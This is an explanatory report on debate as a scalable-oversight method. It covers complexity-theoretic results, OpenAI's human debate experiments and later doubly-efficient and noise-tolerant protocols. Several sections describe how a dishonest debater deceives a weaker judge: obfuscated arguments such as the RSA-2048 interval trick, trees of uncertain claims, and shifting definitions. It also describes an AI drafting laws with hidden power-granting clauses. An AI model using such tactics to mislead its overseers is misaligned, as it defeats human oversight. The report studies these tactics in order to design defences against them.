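# Debate protocols that limit the computation an honest AI debater needs

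## Debate between AI systems and the cost of playing honestly

AI safety via debate is a proposed way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check. Two AI systems argue before a judge who is weaker than either of them, the judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. If arguing for the truth is the winning strategy, a person can reward the system that gives the right answer, even if that person could never have worked it out. The method belongs to scalable oversight, the branch of AI safety research on supervising systems at tasks their supervisors cannot do.

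Whether an honest debater wins depends partly on how much computation it needs to defend the truth. The mathematical theory behind the original proposal put no limit on the computation a debater could use. Real systems have limits, and a dishonest debater can exploit them by using little computation to build an argument that would take more computation to refute than anyone has. Two later designs, doubly-efficient debate (2023) and prover–estimator debate (2025), aim to keep the computation an honest debater needs within practical limits.

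### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei described the debate game in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while working at OpenAI. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a judge reads the exchange and names the winner. The game is zero-sum. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

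"AI safety via debate" illustrates the method with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. All the possible points and counterpoints form a huge tree, but the debate follows a single path down it, on the theory that two strong opponents will steer towards the branch that decides the question. Go works similarly. The best first move depends on an astronomical number of possible continuations, yet a novice can count the score at the end of one game between experts and learn something about who played better.

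Debate rests on a conjecture, which Irving and colleagues state as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In this report, the honest debater is the one who follows the rules of the game and argues for the correct answer. The judge, usually called the "verifier" in the technical papers, is the person or system that decides the winner.

### What perfect play can achieve

To prove results about the game, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time. Its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, n, such as n² or n³. Computer scientists roughly equate polynomial time with "feasible", whereas exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, soon requires more steps than any computer can perform.

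A judge of this sort working alone can settle the yes-or-no problems in the class P, which are those a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. With one helper who supplies evidence x, the judge can settle problems in NP, where every "yes" has a proof that is quick to check, even if it is hard to find. When an opponent can reply with y, the first debater wins if there is some x for which the judge accepts whatever y the opponent chooses. In symbols, this is ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where q is the question, ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for all". Each extra turn adds a quantifier to the front of the formula.

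If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the set of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Because memory can be reused, a computation that needs little of it may still run for an exponential number of steps. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. It also includes simulating a physical system for exponentially many steps, provided that the description of the system at any moment stays small.

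Debate can solve any problem in PSPACE because a standard theorem turns each such problem into a formula of alternating quantifiers followed by a polynomial-time condition H. The debater arguing "true" picks the values of the ∃ variables, the other debater picks the values of the ∀ variables, and the judge evaluates H once on those values. If the formula is true, the first debater has a winning choice at every turn, whatever the opponent does. Debate of this kind cannot solve problems outside PSPACE. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues pointed out in *Writeup*, which describes OpenAI's later experiments, that a computer can solve any such game by backtracking through the possible exchanges one at a time, using only enough memory to hold one exchange.

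The judge has little to do in a debate over how many primes there are below 2ⁿ. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half by subtraction. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two smaller counts must be wrong too, and Bob identifies one that is. Alice splits that half again. After about n rounds, they are arguing over a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

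### Where the cost went

The judge does little work in these games because the debaters do the rest. In a game on a formula with 100 yes-or-no variables, the two sides take turns choosing values, 50 each, and the judge plugs in the 100 values and evaluates one expression. Before making even the first choice, the honest debater has to know which of the two values keeps it in a winning position, and that depends on every choice that could follow. By brute force, this can mean searching up to 2¹⁰⁰ final positions, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Checking them all at a billion billion per second would take some 40,000 years.

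Cleverer search helps, but no known algorithm avoids exponential growth on such formulas in general. With 100 variables, a debater that happens to try the right value first at each of its own turns still has to consider both of the opponent's replies at the other 50, which leaves 2⁵⁰ positions. That is manageable, but 200 variables would leave 2¹⁰⁰. An honest debater that cannot finish the search has to guess, and one wrong guess can lose a winning position. Prime counting has a milder version of this problem. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps to count the primes below 2ⁿ, so an honest answer about the primes below 2¹⁰⁰ would take on the order of 2⁵⁰ steps.

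Irving and colleagues allowed their debaters arbitrary computing power, called the result an analogy, and said they did not expect practical machine learning to achieve all of PSPACE. In their one experiment, two debaters saw a handwritten digit, claimed different labels for it, and took turns revealing pixels to an image classifier that acted as judge. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were random and 88.9% when the debaters chose them; with four, it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. But the debaters picked each pixel by simulating 10,000 continuations of the game, with full access to the judge. This approximates perfect play fairly well on a small image, so the experiment provides little evidence about an honest debater who runs out of computation.

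### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano gave a reason to think that limited computation favours the dishonest debater, who can often build what they called an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that such an argument contains a flaw, but neither can feasibly find it.

Their illustration uses prime numbers. Fast tests can show that a number is composite, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself, without finding any of those factors. If n is an odd prime, then 2 raised to the power n − 1 always leaves remainder 1 on division by n. For n = 91 the remainder is 64, which shows that 91 is composite without revealing its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test is a stronger version of this test and works quickly on numbers hundreds of digits long.

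*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how a dishonest debater can exploit the fact that knowing a number has a factor is different from knowing the factor. Take RSA-2048, a public challenge number of 617 digits that is the product of two large primes. The dishonest debater asserts that it is prime. To support this, it splits the range of possible factors into q intervals and claims that each contains no factor. At most two of these claims are false. The honest debater has run a fast primality test and is certain that at least one claim is false, but has to pick an interval to contest without knowing which claim that is. The dishonest debater then splits that interval into q smaller ones, and the game repeats. With ten intervals a round, the debate reaches single numbers after about 617 rounds.

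To pick an interval that contains a factor, the honest debater would have to factor RSA-2048. Guessing would almost certainly fail, because if both primes are 1,024 bits long, a random number of that length is a factor less than once in 10³⁰⁰ tries. Once the honest debater picks an interval with no factor in it, everything the liar says from then on is true, so the judge checks the last small claim, finds that it holds, and rewards the liar. The liar does very little computation, since it only has to write down the ends of some intervals.

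The honest debater can object that one of the intervals must be wrong. Barnes and Christiano observe that the liar can make the same objection to the honest proof that the primality test works, claiming that some step must be wrong without being able to say which. The two objections look alike to a judge who sees only a few steps of either argument, because every step of the honest argument is correct and so is nearly every step of the dishonest one.

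They did not think this example would defeat debate in practice. An honest debater might persuade the judge that factoring is hard and checking the primality proof is easy, so failing to find an error is much stronger evidence in the second case. But the trick also works without cryptography. Suppose the dishonest debater wants to defend a false statement F. It picks a statement A that, as far as anyone can tell, is as likely to be true as false, and claims both that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false, and which one depends on whether A is true. The debater can then defend each claim in the same way with a new uncertain statement, giving four claims of which one is false, then eight. After 20 rounds there are about a million claims, and only one is false.

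### Is factoring still hard?

The primality example works only while factoring is much harder than testing for primality. As of early December 2026 it is, since no polynomial-time algorithm for factoring on a classical computer is publicly known.

The question came up in November 2026, when rumours spread that an AI company had found one. The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) reported no public confirmation as of 25 November. A different result emerged a few days later. According to Aaronson's *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), Anthropic's AI had discovered a quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, which underlie some newer encryption schemes. Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, could not rule out the remaining rumours but had no specific information to support them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Papers Find Theoretical Weakness in Some Post-Quantum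 Systems* (2026) found nothing in the published work that could break 2,048-bit RSA.

Factoring records are also still far short of RSA-2048. In September 2026 Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors and factored RSA-896, a smaller challenge number. This took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, judged RSA-2048 to be still beyond the reach of classical computers. A rough calculation supports this, using the usual running-time formula for the number field sieve, long the standard method for numbers of this size. RSA-2048 would need tens of billions of times as much work as RSA-896, or around a trillion GPU-years. A sufficiently large quantum computer, which nobody has yet, could factor it in polynomial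 time.

If factoring became easy, debate's neatest counterexample would no longer hold, but the problem would remain, because the construction with uncertain statements would still work. So would the obfuscated arguments that people built in debates about physics puzzles.

### Debates between people at OpenAI

OpenAI ran those debates in the second half of 2019, with people standing in for the AI systems. One debater defended the correct answer to a question, the other defended a clearly worse one, and the judge had less expertise than either. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate. Most questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful understanding and little mathematics. One puzzle is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in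 it melts.

At first the debaters wrote free text, in turns of up to 350 characters, and crowdworkers hired through Mechanical Turk judged the results. The workers tended to rush. Debate was still unreliable with smart, motivated judges who spent around an hour on each one, because dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered the conversation away from their weak points. So the team structured the debates into rounds. In each round both sides made an argument of two to four claims within 250 characters and objected to each other's claims, and the next round covered only one disputed objection. Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity by changing what they meant by a phrase such as "the iceberg's displacement" whenever it suited them. To counter this, the team added cross-examination, in which a debater questions a separate copy of the opponent that cannot see the rest of the debate.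 With human debaters the team could only approximate this, for example by letting a teammate answer.

The remaining problem was an argument too big or confusing for either side to take apart. Barnes encountered it while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She was confident that without friction the jets had to be equal, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that the jets would be unequal. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not say where.

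The work continued in 2020, with contractors among the debaters and judges chosen more carefully. To judge, workers from the crowdwork site Positly had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debates would remain difficult for them. By the end, Barnes and Christiano believed that they could construct a convincing obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied. They laid out several of these arguments as trees of claims, and the only apparent way to find the mistake was to check every node. The honest arguments were also hard to judge. Two of them had around 30 nodes each with less than half of the tree filled in, and at many of the end points a judge would have needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

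This evidence comes from worked examples that were assessed by the people who built them. In the discussion below the post, a reply concedes that the team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Physics puzzles may also be unusually well suited to hiding an error by spreading it thinly over many claims. A comment on a later post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), raises the possibility that this is easy with prime factors but often hard elsewhere, and that the hard cases may be recognisable. That question is still open. But the difficulty arose in ordinary debates about water and ice, without anyone trying to build a cryptographic trap, so it is hard to dismiss as a curiosity.

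One response is to let the honest debater argue that the opponent's whole approach looks suspicious, but an expert's suspicion often comes from having seen many similar problems, which is hard to turn into steps a layperson can check. Another is to make both debaters write out their full arguments beforehand, which works only for arguments short enough to write out. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only what lies in the complexity class MA. This class contains problems where a polynomial-time checker that can use random numbers can verify a complete written proof of polynomial length. They had hoped for PSPACE or, with cross-examination, the still larger class NEXP, where a proof may be exponentially long.

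### Stating a guarantee, and three ways to count the cost

A guarantee for debaters with limited computation has to specify how much computation each party uses. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) gave a definition that does this in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers a small yes-or-no question as a human would, in a single step. Both the debaters and the judge can query the oracle, but only the judge's queries represent actual questions to a person. When a debater queries it during training, the debater is predicting what a person would say, using what it has learned about human judgement.

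In their setup, one debater always argues that the answer is "yes" and the other that it is "no". Completeness means that when the answer is "yes", an honest "yes" debater convinces the judge with probability at least c, whatever the opponent does. Soundness means that when the answer is "no", the judge accepts "yes" with probability at most s if the "no" debater is honest. Here c is above one half and s is below it, and taking the majority verdict over repeated debates widens the gap between them. Some later protocols give graded rewards instead of declaring a winner. For these, completeness means that defending a correct answer earns at least a known minimum reward, and soundness means that defending a wrong one earns less. The primality debate breaks soundness because the correct answer to "is this number prime?" is "no", yet a "no" debater who cannot factor the number loses.

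The word "efficient" can refer to three different quantities in this literature. One is the honest debater's own running time. Another is that running time compared with the opponent's. The last is the number of queries the judge makes to the human-judgement oracle. They can come apart completely:

| Procedure | Honest debater's time | Opponent's time | Judge's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with 100 variables, solved by brute force | up to 2¹⁰⁰ evaluations | about the same, for perfect play | one evaluation |
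| "RSA-2048 is prime", argued by intervals | enough to factor the number | enough to write down interval ends | one small check |
| A person reads a full record of T steps | about T steps | no opponent | up to T queries |

The judge does little work in the first two rows, so a count of human queries alone can make a debate look practical when honest play is infeasible. Comparing the two debaters' computation reveals the problem with the primality debate, where the dishonest debater needs only a tiny fraction of the computation the honest one needs. The debate over the formula with 100 variables would count as perfectly fair by this comparison, although neither debater could do the computation it requires.

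Different measures matter for different purposes. The number of queries matters to someone paying human raters, while the debaters' total computation matters to a company deciding whether it can afford a training run. When the two debaters are copies of one model with the same budget, as in self-play, whether honesty can win depends largely on how much computation the honest debater needs relative to the dishonest one.

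The 2023 protocol bounds the honest debater's own time and the judge's queries, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. The 2025 protocol instead bounds the honest debater's computation relative to its opponent's. Neither bound guarantees that the amount of computation is practical. Under the 2023 protocol, the honest debater's time grows with the length T of the transcript, the full step-by-step record of an argument that people could check. This record may be vastly longer than the reasoning an AI system used to reach its answer.

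## Checking a written-out argument at one disputed step

In the simplest form of doubly-efficient debate, one debater writes out every step behind an answer, the other names a step it considers wrong, and a person checks that one step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues released the design in November 2023 and presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2024. Their first protocols assume that people always answer the same question the same way, and a more complex protocol is needed when their answers vary.

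### The definition

Debater A argues for "yes" and debater B argues for "no". Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure a protocol's resource use by the running time that an honest debater and the judge each need, and by the number of queries the judge makes to the human-judgement oracle.

A doubly efficient protocol requires both the honest debater and the judge to be efficient, whereas the original debate game required this only of the judge. The honest debater's time may grow only polynomially with the length of the question. The judge's time may grow at most in proportion to the length of the question and of a single oracle query. The number of oracle queries should grow more slowly still, and ideally stay constant.

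Completeness and soundness have to hold against an opponent with unlimited time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues present this as a formal version of the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. It also removes the need to estimate how much computation a dishonest model might have. A guarantee that held only against opponents with the same computation as the honest debater could fail if the dishonest debater computed for longer or used something it had worked out earlier in training. When human answers never vary, the outcome doesn't depend on chance and the honest side always wins, so c = 1 and s = 0.

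Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful. The theorems hold even when the dishonest debater is far stronger. They do require the debater with the correct answer to play honestly, but it has an incentive to do so, because an honest strategy within its computational limits wins whatever the opponent does. The theorems don't establish whether training will find that strategy.

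### Halving the computation

Both protocols for unvarying judgements start from a program, M, that everyone agrees on. M can be ordinary code or instructions in plain language, and some of its steps can be oracle queries, such as "is this sentence ambiguous?" Running M takes T steps and gives the correct answer, but the debaters disagree about whether that answer is "yes".

The halving protocol works with configurations, which are snapshots of the computation at one moment. Each contains everything in memory and the current place in the program, so anyone who has it can continue the computation without knowing what happened earlier. The size of a configuration is set by S, the amount of memory the computation uses.

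Debater A claims that M, started on the question, reaches a snapshot with the answer "yes" after T steps. A then states the snapshot halfway through. B says which half is wrong, and A states the snapshot in the middle of that half. They repeat this until only two neighbouring snapshots remain in dispute. The judge checks that every snapshot is a possible configuration of M and carries out the single step between the last two. If that step is an oracle query, the judge puts that query to a person.

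Suppose that M takes a million steps, the true answer is "no", and A's false account first goes wrong at step 700,000. A's snapshot at step 500,000 is correct, so B picks the second half. The snapshot at 750,000 is wrong, so B picks the stretch from 500,000 to 750,000. The next midpoints, 625,000 and 687,500, are correct, and the one after those, 718,750, is wrong. Twenty halvings are enough to narrow the dispute to step 700,000 alone, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Programmers use the same search to find which change broke a piece of software.

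A liar can choose where to put the error during the debate, because it states each snapshot only when the debate reaches it, but the judge still finds the error. At every stage, the disputed stretch starts from a correct snapshot of the computation and ends in a wrong one. B keeps it that way by picking the second half if A's midpoint is correct and the first half if it is wrong. The last remaining step therefore also starts from a correct snapshot and ends in a wrong one, and the judge finds the error by carrying out that step, which proves soundness. For completeness, an honest A runs M once and always states the true snapshot, so the final step is correct whichever halves B picks.

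An honest B can decide which half is wrong by running M from the start of the disputed stretch to its midpoint and comparing the result with A's snapshot. This takes 500,000 steps in the first round, 250,000 in the second and about a million in total. Even if B stores nothing between rounds, the whole debate requires about as much computation from B as solving the problem once.

In Theorem 5.1, Brown-Cohen and colleagues state the general result that the honest debater's time is O(T log T), the judge's time is O(S log T), and the number of queries is constant. The notation O(T log T) means at most some fixed multiple of T log T once T is large. The logarithm in the debater's time comes from recording memory positions. A position among a million memory cells takes 20 bits to record, so simulating one step of M can take some multiple of 20 elementary operations. The logarithm in the judge's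 time is the number of snapshots.

For the million-step computation, the judge handles about 20 snapshots and asks a person at most one question. If each snapshot fits on a page, that is about 20 pages. But if a program reviews 10,000 pages of documents and has to keep them all in memory, each snapshot is at least 10,000 pages long, and the judge would have to handle about 200,000 pages or more.

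### Why shorter snapshots do not work

Barnes and colleagues point out that letting A describe large snapshots briefly instead brings back the ambiguity that dishonest debaters exploited at OpenAI. A short description can fit a huge number of different snapshots. Some of those may follow correctly from the start of the disputed stretch, and others may lead correctly to its end, even though no single snapshot does both. Whichever half B challenges, A can claim to have meant a snapshot that makes that half true.

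Barnes and colleagues' remedy was cross-examination. B questions copies of A saved at the start of the game, which do not know which half is in dispute and so cannot adjust their answers to it. B can ask for any single bit of any snapshot. If the copies answer consistently, their answers determine one snapshot for each moment, and B can search for the error as before. If A later contradicts those answers, B shows the judge the contradiction. The argument assumes that B can predict how copies of A will answer. Barnes and colleagues justified this assumption by treating the two debaters as copies of each other with the same knowledge.

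Brown-Cohen and colleagues adopted the idea and defined it more broadly. In a debate with cross-examination, both debaters and the judge can question separate copies of either debater, and the copies cannot communicate. The judge can also read selected parts of the debate instead of all of it. A language model is easy to copy, because one can run the same model with the earlier messages deleted from its input.

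### Writing out the whole transcript

The second protocol does away with snapshots. It has three moves:

1. A writes out the whole transcript of M, with one entry for what each step wrote. The last entry is the answer.
2. B names one entry that it says is wrong, along with the earlier entries on which it depends.
3. The judge reads only those entries and carries out that one step, asking a person at most one question. A wins if the entry is correct, and B wins if it is not.

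Suppose the true answer is "no" and A's transcript ends in "yes". The last entry differs from the true transcript, so some entry is the first to differ. All the entries before it are correct, and applying M to them gives the true value, which A did not write. B finds this entry by running M and comparing the two transcripts line by line, which proves soundness. If the true answer is "yes", an honest A writes the true transcript, in which every entry follows from earlier ones, so B cannot point to an entry that the judge would reject.

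Under Theorem 5.3, the honest debater's time is again O(T log T), but the judge's is now O(l log T), where l is the length of an oracle query. The judge's time no longer depends on the size of the program's memory. In the million-step computation, if questions to people are up to 250 characters long, or about 2,000 bits, the judge may need to look up 2,000 bits of the transcript at addresses of 20 bits each, for a total of about 40,000 bits. Software can do the lookups, so a person only has to read one short question.

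A must write out the whole argument before learning which entry B will dispute, so A can't change it to suit the challenge. The debaters therefore don't need to question copies of each other, and this protocol relies only on the part of the definition that lets the judge skip the rest of the transcript. Copies become essential when human answers vary, because the debaters then need a way to draw random numbers that neither can rig.

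The proof assumes that the judge can tell which earlier entries a step uses. Otherwise, B could cite the wrong ones and make a correct entry look like a mistake. This problem disappears when the dependencies are public from the start, as in a circuit, a network of simple logic gates with fixed wiring. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little a judge has to read in that case. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other names a gate that is wrong. The judge reads the gate's address, its claimed output and its two inputs. For a circuit of a million gates, this takes 23 bits, with 20 for the address and three for the values.

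Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this with a shorter debate in which the two sides walk from the output gate down to a single input, taking turns choosing a wire. The debaters write much less, but the judge reads more, because the judge must read one bit for every level of the circuit and then the input. If the million gates are arranged in 1,000 levels, that is 1,001 bits. They also prove that the judge must read at least log n bits for any function that depends on all n of its input bits, so little further saving in the judge's reading is possible when everything is written out. These figures count everything the judge reads, including addresses, whereas the 2023 theorems count human questions separately.

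### Contracts and other proposed solutions

The protocols so far need a program that works out the answer. For many tasks people have no such program, though they could check a proposed answer given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main example is writing a legal contract. Nobody can write down a procedure that produces a good contract, but lawyers can check whether each passage of a draft does what it should. Small errors can be expensive. The paper cites a news report about a misplaced comma that cost the US government $38.4 million.

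*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the more sinister example of Robert Moses, a New York official who never held elected office. He drafted state laws containing a few key phrases that gave him enormous power, and legislators passed the laws without noticing. An AI system that drafts laws could do the same. As a remedy, the paper proposes having an equally skilled opponent examine the same text.

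In this version of the protocol, A first supplies a witness, which is a proposed solution with a justification. The program M is now a checking procedure, and the debaters run the transcript protocol on the question and the witness together. For a contract, the witness would be the draft with an explanation of each passage, and M would be an instruction to check every passage against its explanation and look for conflicts between passages.

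Checking each passage in a contract of 1,000, and then every pair for conflicts, takes 500,500 questions. A lawyer who spent a minute on each would need about four working years. In the debate, A writes down the answer it expects a lawyer to give to each question, B names one answer it thinks a lawyer would reject, and a lawyer answers that question. A contract twice as long would have about four times as many pairs, but the lawyer would still answer one question. But that question must contain everything needed to answer it. If the meaning of one passage depends on 20 others, the lawyer needs to see all of them, and l grows.

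In Theorem 7.1, the judge's resource bounds are the same as in Theorem 5.3. The printed statement gives the debaters' time as O(T), but the proof uses the transcript protocol and so supports only O(T log T). Both bounds count only the time after A has the witness, so the theorem does not bound the computation needed to write a good contract.

B has an easier job because it only has to find a fault in the draft it is given, not write a better contract or show that no good one is possible. If a good contract exists and A fails to find it, B wins. This is a reasonable training signal because the reward depends on the draft that A produced.

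People answer the judge's questions only during training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the finished system should still run the debate whenever someone uses it, but without human judges. Users would rely on A's output as long as B raised no objection.

### The argument has to exist in full

All these guarantees depend on A writing out a complete argument, of polynomial length, that a person could check step by step. No one has to read the whole argument, but people must be able to settle any step that B might pick.

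*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses the extended Church–Turing thesis to answer the strongest form of the objection that some AI reasoning cannot be split into steps that people can judge. The thesis holds that one general-purpose computer can simulate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and AI reasoning are both computations, so a version of the reasoning that people can check should be at most polynomially longer. But a polynomial increase can still be enormous. Suppose an AI system reaches an answer in 10,000 steps. If the number of steps in the checkable version is the square of that, a system writing 1,000 steps a second would need a little over a day to write all 100 million. If it is the cube, the system would need about 32 years to write a trillion steps.

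The gap could be that large when a model relies on patterns it picked up in training. A full justification might have to go through a large part of the training data, even though the model uses a quick rule of thumb. Writing out the arithmetic inside the model would let a person check any multiplication, but it would only establish that the model gives this answer. A written-out argument establishes that the answer is correct only if M is a procedure that people already accept as a way of getting correct answers.

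The debaters also have to predict human answers extremely well. In the transcript protocol, A loses if B finds any wrong entry, even one that doesn't affect the final answer. If a transcript had a million entries, all of them predictions, and each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, an honest A would have at least one wrong entry 63% of the time. For a 90% chance of no wrong entries, the error rate would have to be about one in ten million.

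B needs the same skill, because it can overlook a false entry or challenge a true one. When both debaters are copies of one model, they are likely to make the same mistakes, so B could miss exactly the false answers that A has learned to give. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that assuming perfect prediction may overestimate AI systems' ability, and they leave open whether an approximately correct oracle would be enough.

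### Why obfuscated arguments fail here

In the protocols above, the honest debater always has enough computation to find the flaw in a dishonest argument. Each entry in the transcript is either a mechanical step or a human judgement that B can predict, and B needs only one run of M to check them all. The halving protocol narrows the dispute round by round, but B can still find the flaw because it can compute each midpoint itself, so it knows which half to choose.

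The liar also loses the freedom to choose how the argument splits. Someone claiming that RSA-2048 is prime can no longer divide the possible factors into a few intervals, claim that none of them contains a factor, and leave B to guess which interval does. If the agreed program is a fast primality test, the transcript is short and B can find the false entry, but a program that tries every possible factor would produce a transcript too long for anyone to write.

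Doubly-efficient debate is similar to Barnes and Christiano's 2020 suggestion that both debaters write out their full arguments and a model trained to imitate a human looks for the mistakes. In doubly-efficient debate, B looks for the mistakes, and its objection succeeds only if a person agrees with it. This has the advantage that the training signal does not depend on trusting the imitation, but long arguments still take just as much computation to write.

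In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the 2023 protocol avoids obfuscation by abandoning recursion, which they call "a significant sacrifice relative to recursive debate". In their example, a programmer model defends a large change to some software. In a recursive debate, a reviewer model might claim that one function returns the wrong value. The programmer traces the function, the reviewer disputes a call to a library, and the programmer cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version of the library, which a person can quickly check. The programmer has to explain only the disputed code. Under the 2023 protocol, the programmer would have to document in advance how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism.

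*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) also describes doubly-efficient debate as a solution for a more limited class of problems. This fits the slides for the original ICML talk by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, which list obfuscated arguments under future work.

Recursion can greatly shorten the transcript. Suppose an AI system's own argument has 1,000 steps, and each step needs another 1,000 to justify it to a person. The full transcript would have a million steps. In a two-level debate, A would write the first 1,000 steps, B would challenge one, and A would write the 1,000 steps that justify it. That makes 2,000 steps, or one five-hundredth of the full transcript.

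*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this shortcut fails against obfuscated arguments. If neither debater can judge the 1,000 steps at the upper level, A can hide one false answer among them. B then has to expand all 1,000 steps to find it, which again requires a million entries.

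## When human judgements are noisy

The halving and transcript protocols assume that everyone gives the same answer to the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues drop that assumption and treat a judgement as the answer of a randomly chosen person. If three people in four would say "yes" to a question, the judgement is "yes" with probability 3/4. Companies that train language models on human ratings already model the ratings this way.

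If people disagree only mildly, the protocol needs only a small change, which is to have several people vote on the disputed answer. Suppose at least 95% of lawyers would give the same answer to each question about a contract. A writes down the majority answer every time, B disputes one, and five lawyers vote on it. The vote goes against the majority answer only about 0.1% of the time.

Problems arise when human raters disagree on a question. If half of them would say "yes", B can dispute whichever answer A records and win half the time. B also can't find errors by comparing A's transcript with a single correct one, because two honest runs of the same program can produce different transcripts. A dishonest A can answer each contested question in whichever way helps its case, and every answer will be one that many people would have given.

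A can instead state the probability of each answer and let chance pick the entry. This stops A from choosing convenient answers, but A can still misstate the probabilities slightly, and tiny errors can add up. Take a program that asks a million questions and outputs "yes" if the number of "yes" answers is odd. Suppose everyone agrees on every question, so the correct output is certain. If each stated probability is off by one in a million, an error no judge could detect at any single step, the output is wrong about 43% of the time.

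### How sensitive the program is

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore restrict the programs that their protocol covers. Let O be the human-judgement oracle and O′ any other oracle, which may give slightly different probabilities. A program M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every O′,

|P(M says "yes" using O) − P(M says "yes" using O′)| < K × (the largest difference between O and O′ on any one question).

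The Lipschitz constant K limits how far small errors in the human judgements can move the final answer. A program that asks a million people a question and reports one reply chosen at random has a K of about 1, because if every person's probability of saying "yes" moves by at most one percentage point, so does the output's. The odd-or-even program has a K close to a million, its number of steps. K never needs to be much larger than the number of steps, T, because each step can add at most its own error to the total.

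Majority votes fall in between, and K depends on how close the vote is. If a million people split 60 to 40, K is about 10, because the probabilities must move by about ten percentage points before the result changes. If they split almost evenly, K is several hundred.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that a very sensitive computation isn't worth doing accurately. Nobody can measure human opinion without small errors, and a statistic that one person's mistake can reverse is weak evidence about the population. Li and colleagues make a similar point about arguments that rest on published papers. If a claim needs a majority of 99 papers and exactly 50 support it, one bad paper overturns it, whereas a claim that two-thirds support can survive many bad ones. They think people should be very suspicious of an argument that depends so sensitively on fuzzy judgements. The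 stability parameter ρ in prover–estimator debate expresses a related requirement.

This is a reasonable view of evidence, but it excludes some work that people care about. A long mathematical proof fails if one step fails, and so does a security review that has to find every vulnerability. Those tasks fit the noisy model only if people agree almost unanimously on each step, and in that case a small vote on the disputed step solves the problem with less work.

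### A debate about caffeine

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the protocol with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher writes a plan in ordinary language: search for studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, pool the results statistically, and look for reasons they differ. This plan is the program M. Whether a study has a clear flaw is a matter of judgement, so that instruction becomes a series of oracle queries.

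A claims that M outputs "yes" with probability at least 2/3, and B disputes it. They go through the plan step by step, and each step has four parts:

1. A states a probability, p̂, that the entry for this step is "yes", given the earlier entries that the step depends on.
2. Each debater asks a separate copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. Adding the two numbers and dropping any whole part gives a joint random number.
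3. The entry is "yes" if the joint number is at most p̂, and "no" otherwise.
4. B either lets the debate continue or aborts it.

Suppose A states that a rater would find a clear flaw in a study with probability 3/4. If the joint number is 0.31, the entry is "yes" and the study is excluded; if it is 0.92, the study stays in. If B thinks 3/4 is wrong, it aborts, and the judge asks many raters about that study. A wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4, and otherwise B wins. If B never aborts, the last entry decides the debate and the judge consults no humans.

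Neither debater can rig the joint number. If one debater's number is uniformly random and independent of the other's, the fractional part of the total is uniformly random too, however the other number was chosen. The debaters question separate copies to keep the numbers independent, because a debater who heard the other's number before choosing its own could produce any total it liked.

The judge checks only the stated probability, so would not catch an A that ignored the coin and wrote down a different entry. The proof assumes that the entry always follows the coin, which software can enforce.

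Theorem 6.2 bounds the time and oracle queries the protocol needs for a K-Lipschitz program with T steps and queries of length l. The honest debater runs in O(K²T log T) time. The judge runs in O(K² + l log T) time and makes O(K²) queries to the oracle. Completeness is 3/5 and soundness is 2/5, so the debater with the correct answer wins at least 60% of the time against an opponent with unlimited computation.

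Theorem 7.2 extends this to tasks where people have no plan. The researcher asks only whether caffeine improves learning, and A has to supply the plan and a justification of each part, which together make up the witness. M becomes an instruction to check that every part of the plan is clearly correct and then carry it out. Once A has the witness, the bounds are the same as in Theorem 6.2. The theorem covers the noisy version of the class MA.

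### Why small lies stay small

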